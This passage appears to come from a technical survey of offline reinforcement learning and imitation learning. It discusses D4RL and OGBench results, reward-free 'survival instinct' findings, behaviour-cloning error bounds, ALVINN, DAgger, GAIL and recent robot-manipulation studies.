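*D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) is a widely used benchmark for offline RL. Each task has a fixed dataset, typically of a million steps, and a simulator for scoring the finished policy. A score of 0 matches random actions and 100 matches an expert, which for the walking robots is a fully trained SAC agent. To make the "medium" datasets, Fu and colleagues trained a SAC agent online, stopped early and recorded its behaviour. The "random-expert" datasets mix expert behaviour with random actions.

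Kumar and colleagues report these scores, averaged over four seeds:

| Dataset | SAC | Behaviour cloning | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium | −4.3 | 36.1 | 44.4 |
| hopper-medium | 0.8 | 29.0 | 58.0 |
| walker2d-medium | 0.9 | 6.6 | 79.2 |
| halfcheetah-expert | −1.9 | 107.0 | 104.8 |
| hopper-expert | 0.7 | 109.0 | 109.9 |
| walker2d-expert | −0.3 | 125.7 | 153.9 |
| halfcheetah-random-expert | 53.0 | 1.3 | 92.5 |
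| hopper-random-expert | 5.6 | 10.1 | 110.5 |
| antmaze-umaze | 0.0 | 65.0 | 74.0 |
| antmaze-medium-play | 0.0 | 0.0 | 61.2 |
| antmaze-large-play | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 |

On the medium datasets, SAC does about as badly as random actions, although an SAC policy collected the data. CQL beats cloning on all three. On the expert datasets, cloning is level with CQL for two robots and behind for the third, which makes sense because a good copy of an expert leaves little to improve. The mixtures separate the two methods most clearly. Cloning copies the good and bad halves alike, while CQL can use the rewards to tell them apart. (Some of the paper's other comparisons need care. The baseline scores for walker2d-medium-expert and walker2d-mixed are identical in every column, probably because of a copying error.)

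In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze, and the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. In the "play" datasets, the robot walks between hand-picked places that need not include the evaluation's start or goal, so the learner has to join parts of different trips. Fu and colleagues call this stitching. If one trip goes from A to B and another from B to C, Q-learning first learns that B is a good place on the way to C, then passes that value back to A. This is the same bootstrapping that spreads errors, but in AntMaze it is the reason to use offline RL.

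### OGBench in 2026

*What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026) describes D4RL's standard tasks as saturated since 2024, and recent papers use a harder suite, OGBench. OGBench began as a test of whether a learner could reach any goal it was given. The version for ordinary offline RL fixes one goal per task and rewards the learner for reaching it. According to *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026), OGBench's "navigate" and "play" datasets contain coherent, near-expert behaviour, the "stitch" datasets require the learner to combine segments, and the "noisy" datasets come from less structured exploration.

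Offline RL does much better than cloning on some of these tasks. On the first four antmaze-large tasks in *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), cloning succeeds 0 to 29 per cent of the time and the paper's method succeeds 86 to 98 per cent of the time. Bigger mazes are still hard. In *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the new method averages about 90 per cent on antmaze-large but only 28 per cent on antmaze-giant, where it solves one task 76 per cent of the time and never solves another.

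Chung, Lee and Oh (2026) ran a broader comparison, without CQL, in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models*. Across 50 standard tasks, implicit Q-learning, a popular method that avoids evaluating untested actions, succeeded 23 per cent of the time. Their own method, which learns to predict states many steps ahead, succeeded 55 per cent of the time on those tasks, 39 per cent on 25 noisy tasks and 22 per cent on 25 tasks with especially long horizons.

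One control shows how much the quality of the log matters. It estimated values from longer stretches of logged behaviour, which reduces reliance on bootstrapping but ties the estimates to what the earlier policy did next. It scored 52 per cent on the standard tasks, close to the new method, but 23 per cent on the noisy ones.

Offline RL also does not always beat cloning on OGBench. On a large maze in the goal-conditioned version, *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports a 25 per cent success rate for plain cloning, higher than for three of the eleven reinforcement learning methods tested.

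All these benchmarks make offline RL look better than it would in practice, because researchers can tune in a simulator. *Retimed Bellman Flows* (2026), for example, reports the best checkpoint from each training run, which requires testing several policies in the environment. Fu and colleagues recognized this problem early and set aside some tasks for tuning and others for the final score, because a team with only a log cannot test twenty values of $\alpha$ in the environment and keep the best one.

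### Reward labels without a reward function

The table in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) marks external reward as absent for offline RL because the learner cannot query one. But CQL's target includes the reward of every logged transition, so CQL, unlike behaviour cloning in the same row, cannot run on a log without reward labels. Anyone using the table to choose a method therefore needs to check whether the "behaviour dataset" includes rewards.

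Even without a simulator, a reward function would be more useful than reward labels, because the learner could use it to score the old transitions for a new task and train on them. OGBench does this to turn one log into several tasks with different goals. A hospital whose records are scored only for survival cannot train a policy to reduce pain until someone scores the records again for pain.

The table also lists "yes or no" for a learned reward model because some methods need one and others don't. CQL doesn't, because it uses rewards only for transitions in the log. Chung and colleagues' method generates future states that may not be in the log, so it fits a reward model to the labels and uses that model to score those states.

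### Good policies from wrong rewards

On some benchmarks, the reward labels matter less than one would expect. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the logged rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negative of the true rewards. They trained about 16,000 agents using five offline algorithms, including CQL. On some Hopper logs, agents trained on wrong rewards beat both cloning and the policy that had collected the data. A few also beat agents trained on the true rewards.

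The walker's log illustrates part of the explanation. If every reward in the nine-and-one log were zero, CQL with a uniform $\mu$ and $\alpha = 0.5$ would value "safe" at 0.2 and "short" at −2. It would still choose correctly, because the penalty alone favours the route that appears most often in the log, which here is the better one.

But this only explains how a learner could match the logged behaviour, not how it could beat it. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to the combination of pessimism and a helpful bias in many logs. Pessimistic algorithms avoid actions that may eventually lead outside the data, which gives the agent what they call a survival instinct. The bias is that longer episodes often have higher total reward. A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so the longest episodes are those in which it stayed upright, and these also tend to have the highest total reward.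 An agent that tries to stay within the data for as long as possible therefore learns not to fall. Cloning doesn't take later consequences into account, so it will copy a common action even if that action leads to a fall twenty steps later.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world where an agent should reach a key and avoid lava. Episodes end early if the agent touches the lava, while an agent that reaches the key can stay there forever. A pessimistic learner finds the key with all three kinds of wrong reward, but cloning fails. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately maximises whatever reward it receives while staying within the data, so a wrong reward does little damage if every policy that stays within the data is good.

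The effect depends heavily on the log:

- All HalfCheetah episodes last 1,000 steps, so survival says nothing about quality. Agents with wrong rewards mostly did no better than cloning.
- Logs that mix many earlier policies offer many ways to survive, some of them poor. Agents with wrong rewards generally did worse there than agents with the true ones.
- CQL was among the less robust algorithms. With wrong rewards it failed almost completely on Walker2d logs of less than expert quality.

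The setup also helped, because Li and colleagues removed the final transitions from Hopper and Walker2d episodes when training on wrong rewards. Otherwise, an agent with negated rewards, which loses points for every good step, could have learned that falling over ends the losses.

Reward labels still matter in practice. In the walker's log of ninety short trips and ten safe ones, CQL would choose "short" with zero rewards but chooses "safe" with the true rewards at the same $\alpha$. However, the results make a high D4RL score weaker evidence, since an algorithm may earn it without making much use of the reward. Li and colleagues suggest also training each algorithm on wrong rewards as a control. This seems a sensible precaution that takes little extra work, and it would also help with real logs, where nobody knows in advance how biased the data is.

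### When offline RL beats cloning

If the log comes from an expert, cloning is simpler and needs no rewards. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, asked when the extra trouble of offline RL is worthwhile. Their analysis uses a number $C^*$ that measures how well the log covers the best policy's behaviour. It is 1 if the log comes from the best policy itself, and higher if the log neglects situations which that policy would visit. For tasks whose total reward is at most 1, they bound the expected shortfall from the best policy. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds are

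$$\text{cloning: } \frac{(C^*-1)H}{2} + \frac{|\mathcal{S}|H}{N}, \qquad \text{offline RL: } \sqrt{\frac{C^*|\mathcal{S}|H}{N}} + \frac{C^*|\mathcal{S}|H}{N},$$

where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states, $N$ is the number of logged transitions and $H$ is the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$.

More data shrinks the whole offline RL bound toward zero, but only the second part of the cloning bound. Suppose $H = 100$ and $|\mathcal{S}|H/N = 0.01$. With a perfect expert, the bounds are 0.01 for cloning and 0.11 for offline RL. If $C^*$ rises to 1.01, the cloning bound rises to 0.51, while the offline RL bound barely changes. These are worst-case guarantees, not forecasts, but they show why a slightly imperfect expert can change which method is the better choice.

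With perfect expert data and no further assumptions, no offline method can improve on cloning's worst case by more than logarithmic factors. The analysis identifies several situations that favour offline RL:

- The starting states in use differ from those in the log.
- Only a few decisions are critical, such as steering through a narrow doorway, and many actions are good enough elsewhere. Rewards help the learner find these actions, whereas cloning tries to copy the expert everywhere.
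- The task is long and the log includes mistakes and recoveries.
- Parts of several mediocre episodes can be stitched into a good one.

The experiments mostly agree. On three simulated robot tasks, with equal amounts of data, the success rates were as follows:

| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL untuned, expert data | CQL tuned, expert data | CQL, noisy expert data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open-grasp | 33% | 23% | 52% | 92% |
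| close-open-grasp | 17% | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| pick-place-open-grasp | 15% | 12% | 24% | 86% |

Untuned CQL is no better than cloning overall. The researchers tuned it without rollouts, by watching how the learned values changed during training and adjusting the network's capacity when those values suggested overfitting or underfitting. Cloning still did better than tuned CQL on some expert data, including human demonstrations of opening a door, where cloning succeeded 86 per cent of the time and tuned CQL 79 per cent.

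The largest gains came from changing the data, since CQL learned far more from an expert's noisy attempts than from flawless ones. Kumar, Hong and colleagues recommend collecting such attempts where this is easy, for example by running a cloned policy and saving both its failures and its successes. This is only practical where failures do little harm. The hospital has to rely on its existing records, which may not contain enough variety.

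## Behaviour cloning: demonstrations and nothing else

Behaviour cloning needs only a log of what a competent person did, without rewards. It trains a model to predict the recorded actions, much as an image classifier is trained to predict labels. The usual early example is ALVINN, a neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University.

### ALVINN

*ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) describes a network with 1,217 inputs. A video image of 30 by 32 pixels supplied 960 of them and a laser range finder supplied 256. The last recorded whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. The inputs fed 29 hidden units, which fed 45 outputs for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. The van followed the direction with the highest output.

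*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* cites this system as an example of mimicking human driving, but the 1988 version learned from 1,200 simulated road images, not from a driver. Each image was paired with the curve that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. The images showed the road from many positions and angles, including some from which the van had to steer back. After training, the network drove a 400-metre path through woodland at half a metre per second.

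Simulated roads took about six hours of computer time to generate, and a network trained only on gentle synthetic curves handled sharp real ones poorly. So in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau (1991) recorded a human driver instead, using the camera image as the state and the driver's steering as the action.

This created a problem that the 1988 paper had predicted. A good driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings never show what to do when the van has drifted a metre to the left. Pomerleau used software to shift each image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 0.25 metres, and corrected the steering label for each shift. Each recorded image became 15 training examples, 14 of which showed the van off-centre.

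Training on long straight stretches could also make the network lose its ability to take bends. To prevent this, Pomerleau kept a buffer of 200 road scenes and replaced 15 in each training cycle: ten for which the network already predicted the steering well, and five chosen at random. After about five minutes of human driving at 4 miles per hour, the network could steer at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

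To make the shifted images, Pomerleau had to know how the road would look from a metre to the left and which way to steer from there. Nobody has a comparable formula for a patient whose treatment has gone off course, so the hospital could not create examples of how to correct it in this way.

### The training objective

Given a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of state–action pairs, cloning chooses the policy that makes the recorded actions most likely:

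$$\pi_{\text{BC}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

The formula contains no reward, no dynamics and no next state, so splitting the log into separate pairs and shuffling them would not change the result. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, a common choice of probability distribution is a normal distribution of fixed width centred on the predicted action. Maximising the likelihood then means minimising the squared error between predicted and recorded actions.

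If the policy can represent any distribution, it copies the proportions in the log. From the walker's log of nine safe episodes and one short one, it learns to choose "safe" 90 per cent of the time, for an expected return of 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 1 = 7.3. More data in the same proportions would not raise this to 8. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, point out that an imitator is not generally meant to outperform its expert.

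Squared error works poorly when there are two good actions. If half the recorded drivers turn left at a fork and half turn right, the prediction with the lowest squared error is straight ahead, between the two roads. ALVINN's separate outputs could represent both directions, but the stronger one could change from image to image, and Pomerleau reported that the van's steering often oscillated at forks. Many current robot policies instead use diffusion, which refines random noise step by step into an action, so different starting noise can lead to a left turn or a right turn.

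### How errors compound

A low error rate on recorded data does not guarantee good performance, because the policy's own mistakes take it to states that the expert never visited. A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the policy makes an error at each step with probability $\varepsilon$, and an error loses that step and the rest of the episode. Step $t$ survives only if the first $t$ steps are all free of errors, which has probability $(1-\varepsilon)^t$. The expected number of lost steps is therefore

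$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{H}\big[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\big] = H - \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^H\big)}{\varepsilon}.$$

When $\varepsilon H$ is small, each term is close to $\varepsilon t$ and the sum is close to $\varepsilon H^2/2$. If the policy could instead repair every error at once, it would lose only the steps on which it erred, or $\varepsilon H$ on average. For an error rate of one in a thousand, the results are:

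| Horizon $H$ | Steps lost if an error ruins the rest | Steps lost if every error is repaired at once | $\varepsilon H^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 1 | 1,000 |

Without any repairs, doubling the horizon from 100 to 200 steps almost quadruples the loss. The policy would then need an error rate of about one in 50,000 to get the loss at 100 steps down to 0.1.

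The last column gives a general bound. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the bound on cloning's shortfall grows with the square of the horizon $H$. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result for tasks in which each step has a cost between 0 and 1. If the policy disagrees with the expert with probability $\varepsilon$ on the states the expert visits, its expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most $\varepsilon H^2$. They also note that the extra cost does grow quadratically on some problems.

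The bound is loose because $\varepsilon$ covers only the expert's states. A network that steers correctly in 999 of 1,000 images from the middle of the road might steer correctly in only half the images from the verge, or in none. Ross and colleagues also prove a better bound, $u\varepsilon H$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small. But this bound requires the error rate to be $\varepsilon$ on the states the learner reaches, and cloning has no training data from those states, which DAgger addresses.

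### Cloning text

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a language model on example responses, is behaviour cloning. The state is the text so far and the action is the next token. If the prompt is "The colour of the sky" and the demonstrated response is "is blue", the first state is the prompt and its action is "is". The second state is the prompt plus "is", and its action is "blue". Sun (2024) shows that the usual fine-tuning loss is the cloning objective applied to these state-action pairs.

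*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* also classes pre-training, in which a model first learns to predict large amounts of general text, as behaviour cloning. The loss is the same, but most of the people who wrote that text weren't demonstrating how to answer questions, so the text is better described as a behaviour dataset than as a set of demonstrations.

During training, the model always predicts the next token from correct earlier ones, but when it writes, its own tokens become part of the state. Ross and colleagues cite a constructed sequence prediction example in which this difference makes the number of mistakes grow quadratically with the length of the sequence. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 100 outputs, their formula gives 4.7 expected mistakes, rather than the 0.1 expected if mistakes did not cause further ones. Mistakes do less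 damage in ordinary text, since a poor word need not ruin the sentence and a later one can correct it.

Sun derives a variant of fine-tuning that gives earlier tokens more weight. Standard fine-tuning weights every token equally, even though earlier tokens affect more of the response. Sun's objective is to match how often the expert reaches each state and takes each action there, which gives a token at position $k$ in a response of length $K$ a weight of $(K-k)/K$. A token nine-tenths of the way through therefore counts a tenth as much as the first. Sun interprets this weighting as a way to limit compounding errors but doesn't test whether it helps.

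The same paper explains why cloning tends to cover every kind of response in the data. The objective heavily penalises a policy for giving very little probability to something the expert did, so the model spreads its probability across all the demonstrated answers. Sun concludes that this kind of fine-tuning is better suited to closed-ended tasks.

### Cloned robots in 2025 and 2026

Behaviour cloning is also the most common way to train robot arms to handle objects from camera images, according to *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025). The demonstrations usually come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely while a computer records the camera images and commands. Simple versions can work with little data. *TeleDex* (2026) reports that a basic network trained on 120 teleoperated episodes moved two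 pieces of fruit onto a plate in 16 of 20 simulated attempts.

A team at the Toyota Research Institute (TRI) tested whether demonstrations of other tasks help a robot learn a new one. They trained a diffusion policy on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, fine-tuned it on one task at a time, and compared it with single-task policies trained from scratch. They ran 1,800 real-world trials on a two-armed robot, with 50 trials per policy for each task and condition. The evaluators did not know which policy was in control, the trial order was random, and an image overlay helped them put the objects in the same starting positions each time.

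One of the new tasks was to set a breakfast table. The single-task policy never completed it, while the fine-tuned policy sometimes did. Even when fine-tuned on 15 per cent of the task's demonstrations, the policy completed significantly more of the intermediate steps than the single-task policy trained on all of them. The task had 229 demonstrations, according to the evaluation data released with the study in 2026, so 15 per cent is about 34.

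The broader training also helped with unfamiliar conditions. The fine-tuned policies were significantly better than the single-task ones on three of 16 simulated tasks under normal conditions, and on ten of them when the team changed features such as lighting, textures and camera positions. All 16 tasks had been part of the earlier training. This suggests that varied demonstrations reduce the harm from distribution shift, even without a reward or any practice. The statistics cover variation between trials but not between training runs, so they don't show how much the results would change if the team retrained the policies.

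Policies sometimes failed because they copied the demonstrations too faithfully. Some recordings began with a pause because the operator or the software was slow to start, and policies trained on them had trouble starting to move. Removing the idle frames improved the single-task policies in simulation. Without a reward to indicate that waiting achieves nothing, a cloned policy learns the pause as part of the task.

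ALVINN's problem with recovery also persists. In *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity*, Abbas, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 281 imitation policies to make a robot with a five-fingered hand unplug a network cable from one socket and plug it into another. Across about 1,700 real trials, policies that learned the whole task succeeded at most 10 per cent of the time. The best systems learned grasping and insertion separately, used conventional motion planning in between, and succeeded every time. This may be partly because errors have less room to compound in shorter learned segments, but the researchers did not isolate the effect of splitting the task. The perfect scores also come from few trials, and their confidence intervals extend down to 69 per cent.

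Abbas and colleagues also recorded people correcting a bad grasp or a misaligned plug. Adding these recovery episodes raised one system's success rate from 50 to 80 per cent, although the difference was not statistically significant. Pomerleau's argument would lead us to expect this increase, but a person had to act out the mistakes because shifting an image could not produce them.

The same experiments show that cloned policies are hard to compare without running them. Loss on held-out demonstrations was not consistently related to success on the robot. Of 67 measures computed from recordings, only five reliably tracked insertion success, and only within one family of policies. All five related to how smooth and direct the predicted motion was. None of the 67 tracked grasping success. Abbas and colleagues suggest that grasps fail at first contact, which replayed recordings can't reproduce.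 Loss on held-out demonstrations, like $\varepsilon$ in the quadratic bound, measures the policy's errors only in states the expert visited. So although cloning needs no environment for training, a team will usually want one for testing.

### Four rows in the table

Behaviour cloning appears in four rows of the published table: offline RL, imitation learning, inverse RL and offline inverse RL. It can run in all four settings because each supplies recorded states and actions. The settings differ only in how much other information it leaves unused.

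In offline RL, behaviour cloning doesn't use the logged rewards. In imitation learning, it doesn't use the environment, where practice could have exposed the policy's mistakes. In inverse RL, it uses neither the environment nor a learned reward, so the tick for a learned reward in that row doesn't apply to cloning. In offline inverse RL, it doesn't infer a reward.

Cloning could also be used in the learning-from-demonstrations setting, since that row includes a behaviour dataset too, but the table lists only algorithms there that also use the external reward. Because cloning requires so little, it is a useful baseline in all these settings. If a method that uses rewards or rollouts can't beat a cloned policy trained on the same demonstrations, the extra inputs have not yet been worth obtaining.

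## DAgger and GAIL: demonstrations plus an environment to practise in

A cloned policy has no demonstrations for the states that its own mistakes lead to. DAgger and GAIL both find these states by running the policy in an environment. In DAgger, the expert then shows what to do in them. GAIL needs no further input from the expert and instead scores new behaviour by how closely it resembles the original demonstrations.

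### The DAgger loop

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, comes from the 2011 paper in which Ross and colleagues also analysed cloning. It works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains a first policy on the recorded states and actions, as in ordinary cloning.
2. The learner runs its latest policy and records the states it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of those states with the action they would have taken.
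4. The learner adds the new pairs to the dataset and trains a new policy on everything collected so far.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the learner keeps whichever policy does best in validation.

When a partly trained policy lets the van drift towards the verge, DAgger records the view from there and the driver's correction. Pomerleau had to simulate such views and corrections by shifting images. The expert can also take some of the actions during early rollouts, because a poor first policy may spend most of its time in states that a better one would never reach.

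After enough rounds, the expected cost of at least one of the policies exceeds the expert's by at most about $u\varepsilon H$ plus a constant. This is the better of the two bounds in the previous section, but $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate of the best single policy on all the states collected. It may be higher than cloning's error rate, since one model has to fit the expert's behaviour on the verge as well as on the road.

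The proof treats training as a repeated game in which each round presents new states. In each round, DAgger uses the policy that would have done best in the earlier rounds, and under suitable conditions its average error approaches that of the best fixed policy. Because each policy is tested on the states it reached itself, a low average error means that at least one policy does well on its own states. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that replacing retraining on the whole dataset with other updates, such as gradient descent on each new batch, can give similar guarantees.

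Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on the racing game Super Tux Kart, where a linear model learned to steer from small images and a human supplied the correct steering. The track floats in space, so a bad turn sends the kart over the edge. Extra laps of expert driving did not improve the cloned policy, because the laps were very similar. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds of training and never did after 15, when the expert had labelled about 50 minutes of driving.

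In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often left Mario stuck against an obstacle, because the expert always jumped well before reaching one. The policy trained with DAgger got stuck too, but the expert then labelled those situations with the right action, and the policy learned to get free. The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where each predicted letter helps to predict the next. DAgger raised character accuracy from 83.6 to 85.5 per cent. A wrong letter changes only a small part of the next input, so errors compounded less.

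### The queryable expert

DAgger needs an expert who can answer questions about any state the learner reaches. A behaviour dataset can't replace the expert, because it is collected before the learner makes its mistakes. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar acknowledge this requirement in a remark, but their table doesn't include DAgger or have a column for such an expert.

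The hospital from earlier has experts to ask but no environment to practise in. Its doctors could say how they would treat a patient described on paper, but the learner would have to treat real patients to find out which conditions its own errors lead to. A company with a driving simulator and recordings of a driver who has since left can let the learner practise, but it can no longer ask the driver what to do.

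Human experts can also find the questions awkward. A driver, for example, has to name a steering angle for a car that the policy is steering. A program is often easier to query. The Mario expert was a planner that had access to the game's internal state and could simulate the results of its actions exactly. DAgger used its answers to train a policy that needed only features of the game image.

### GAIL's discriminator and policy

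Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, designed GAIL for a learner with demonstrations and an environment but no reward and no further access to the expert. It trains two networks. The discriminator $D(s,a)$ estimates the probability that a state–action pair came from the learner, and the policy tries to make its behaviour indistinguishable from the expert's. The objective, as the survey *Imitation Learning* (2021) writes it, with an entropy bonus added, is

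$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{D}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log D(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big)\big] - \lambda\,\mathcal{H}(\pi),$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. Each round has three steps. The learner produces rollouts, the discriminator takes a gradient step towards telling them from the demonstrations, and the policy takes a reinforcement learning step with $-\log D(s,a)$ as its reward. For the last step GAIL uses trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far the policy can move in one update, much as PPO does.

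Suppose the walker's guide always takes the safe route, and the learner currently chooses each route half the time. The best possible discriminator divides the learner's visits to each pair by the two parties' combined visits:

| State and action | Expert's visits per episode | Learner's visits per episode | $D$ | Reward, $-\log D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, safe | 1 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 1.10 |
| B, safe | 1 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 1.10 |
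| A, short | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The safe route now earns 2.20 and the short one earns nothing, so the policy shifts towards "safe", even though nobody has supplied a reward. Once the learner always takes the safe route, $D$ is ½ for both state-action pairs on that route, and the discriminator can do no better than guess.

Cloning would have learned the same thing more easily. GAIL's advantage is in states that the demonstrations don't cover. If the recordings never show the van at the verge, every action there looks unlike the expert's. But steering back soon brings the van to the middle of the road, where its behaviour earns reward again, while steering further away does not. Reinforcement learning can learn this from rollouts, without the expert labelling the correct action at the verge.

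The quantity GAIL matches is the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state–action pair, with later visits discounted:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

A policy's expected return is the sum of its occupancy measure $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ times the reward over all state–action pairs. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected return under any reward for states and actions, even an unspecified one. But exact matching would be a poor goal with few demonstrations, because the policy could never visit a pair missing from them. Ho and Ermon therefore use a softer measure of difference. Apart from the entropy bonus, it amounts to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the policy's and the expert's occupancy measures.

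"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" reports results on simulated physical control tasks with various amounts of expert data. GAIL beat competing methods by a wide margin on the complex, high-dimensional tasks, according to the paper, which also argues that behavioural cloning tends to succeed only with a lot of data. GAIL makes up for scarce demonstrations by practising in the environment, and may need a great deal of practice because TRPO learns only from fresh rollouts.

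The table marks GAIL as having no learned reward, which is true only in a narrow sense. The discriminator supplies a reward, but that reward changes with the policy and stops distinguishing the learner from the expert once training succeeds. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) also warns that this reward may not correspond to a true one. It can even encourage the wrong behaviour. For example, a discriminator that had learned nothing and returned ½ everywhere would give a reward of 0.69 at every step, which would favour the longer route whatever the expert did.

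### Are the dynamics "essential"?

Sun and van der Schaar conclude that access to the dynamics is "essential" because it allows a learner to match distributions and so reduces compounding errors. Their evidence is that cloning's error bound grows with $H^2$, while DAgger's grows with $H$. But DAgger has both an environment and an expert it can query, so the comparison can't show which of them helps.

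Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues separated the two in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020). Their tasks have a finite set of states and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and the expert may follow a different rule at each step. For a deterministic expert, they bound how far the learner's expected return can fall below the expert's in the worst case. The last column gives these bounds, ignoring constant factors, for $|\mathcal{S}| = 100$, $H = 100$ and $N = 100{,}000$, where the highest possible return is 100.

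| What the learner has | Worst-case shortfall | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ expert episodes | $\lvert\mathcal{S}\rvert H^2/N$ | 10 |
| $N$ episodes of its own, with an expert to query | $\lvert\mathcal{S}\rvert H^2/N$ | 10 |
| $N$ expert episodes and the full dynamics | at most $\lvert\mathcal{S}\rvert H^{3/2}/N$ | 1 |

In this analysis, access to the environment's dynamics helps the learner, but being able to query the expert does not. The worst case for queries is a task in which any action other than the expert's leads to a dead end with no reward. The learner can't learn anything useful in the dead end, so it learns most by following the expert's advice at every step, which gives it the same data as ordinary demonstrations.

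Known dynamics help because the learner can work out where each action would take it. Rajaraman and colleagues' algorithm, MIMIC-MD, copies the expert in every state that appears in the first half of the demonstrations. For the other states, it chooses actions so that the resulting visits match those in the second half as closely as possible. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues later proved in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) that no algorithm can improve on the exponent of 3/2 in general.

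This result assumes the transition rule is fully known, whereas GAIL has only rollouts. The follow-up describes GAIL as an approximate, sample-based method for the same kind of problem. But the 2020 paper conjectures that ordinary distribution matching can't achieve MIMIC-MD's rate, because it may deviate from the expert even in states where the demonstrations show what to do.

The follow-up also compares learning from a teacher with learning from a reward. The worst-case rate for online reinforcement learning is $\sqrt{H^3|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|/N}$, which is about 45 in the example if there are two actions, compared with 10 for plain demonstrations. The comparison slightly favours imitation, which aims only to match the expert, while reinforcement learning aims for the best policy. Still, it suggests that a good teacher can be more useful than a reward.

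### Recoverability and shared parameters

In most tasks, not every mistake leads to a dead end. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, measure how recoverable mistakes are with a parameter, $\mu$, which plays the same role as Ross and colleagues' $u$. It is the largest expected return that one wrong action can lose if the expert makes all later decisions. In the walker's world, a wrong choice in A reduces the expected return from 8 to 1, so $\mu = 7$. On an open road, where a driver can correct a bad turn within seconds, $\mu$ may be small however long the trip. If there are dead ends everywhere, $\mu$ can be as large as the horizon, $H$. The bound in DAgger's guarantee grows with $\mu H$, so it is linear in $H$ on the open road and quadratic when $\mu$ is as large as $H$.

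The same paper also gives a better guarantee for cloning. Suppose that the expert is deterministic, that the learner's set of candidate policies $\Pi$ includes the expert's, and that total reward lies between 0 and $R$. If cloning minimises the log loss, which is the objective given in the previous section, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its shortfall after $n$ demonstrations is at most

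$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

With a reward of up to 1 per step, $R$ equals $H$. If the policy uses the same parameters at every time step, as almost all neural network policies do, $\log|\Pi|$ need not grow with the horizon, and the bound is linear in $H$. If the policy has separate parameters for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $H$ too, and the bound is quadratic.

The proof counts whole episodes instead of single errors. Until the learner first disagrees with the expert, both are in the same states, so an episode is equally likely to contain a disagreement whichever of them is acting. The learner therefore loses at most $R$ times that probability. Demonstrations are good at detecting disagreements, because a candidate that disagrees with the expert at least once in 1 per cent of episodes has less than a 1 per cent chance of fitting 500 demonstrations perfectly, however long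 they are.

This is compatible with the $\varepsilon H^2$ bound, because mistakes still compound but the per-step error rate $\varepsilon$ can shrink as episodes get longer. It is also compatible with Rajaraman and colleagues' result. In their hardest task, each safe step leads to a randomly chosen state, and the learner fails if it meets one that the demonstrations missed. If the expert's rule differs at every step, 100,000 episodes give 100,000 examples of what to do at step 40, but if the rule is always the same, they give ten million, because examples from every step apply. Having the same rule throughout therefore reduces the chance of meeting an unfamiliar state by a factor of up to $H$, and the worst case falls from about 10 to about 0.1.

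| Expert's rule | Effect of a wrong action | Cloning | With expert queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different at each step | Irreversible | $H^2$ | $H^2$ |
| Different at each step | Soon corrected | $H^2$ | $H$ |
| Same at every step | Either | $H$ | $H$ |

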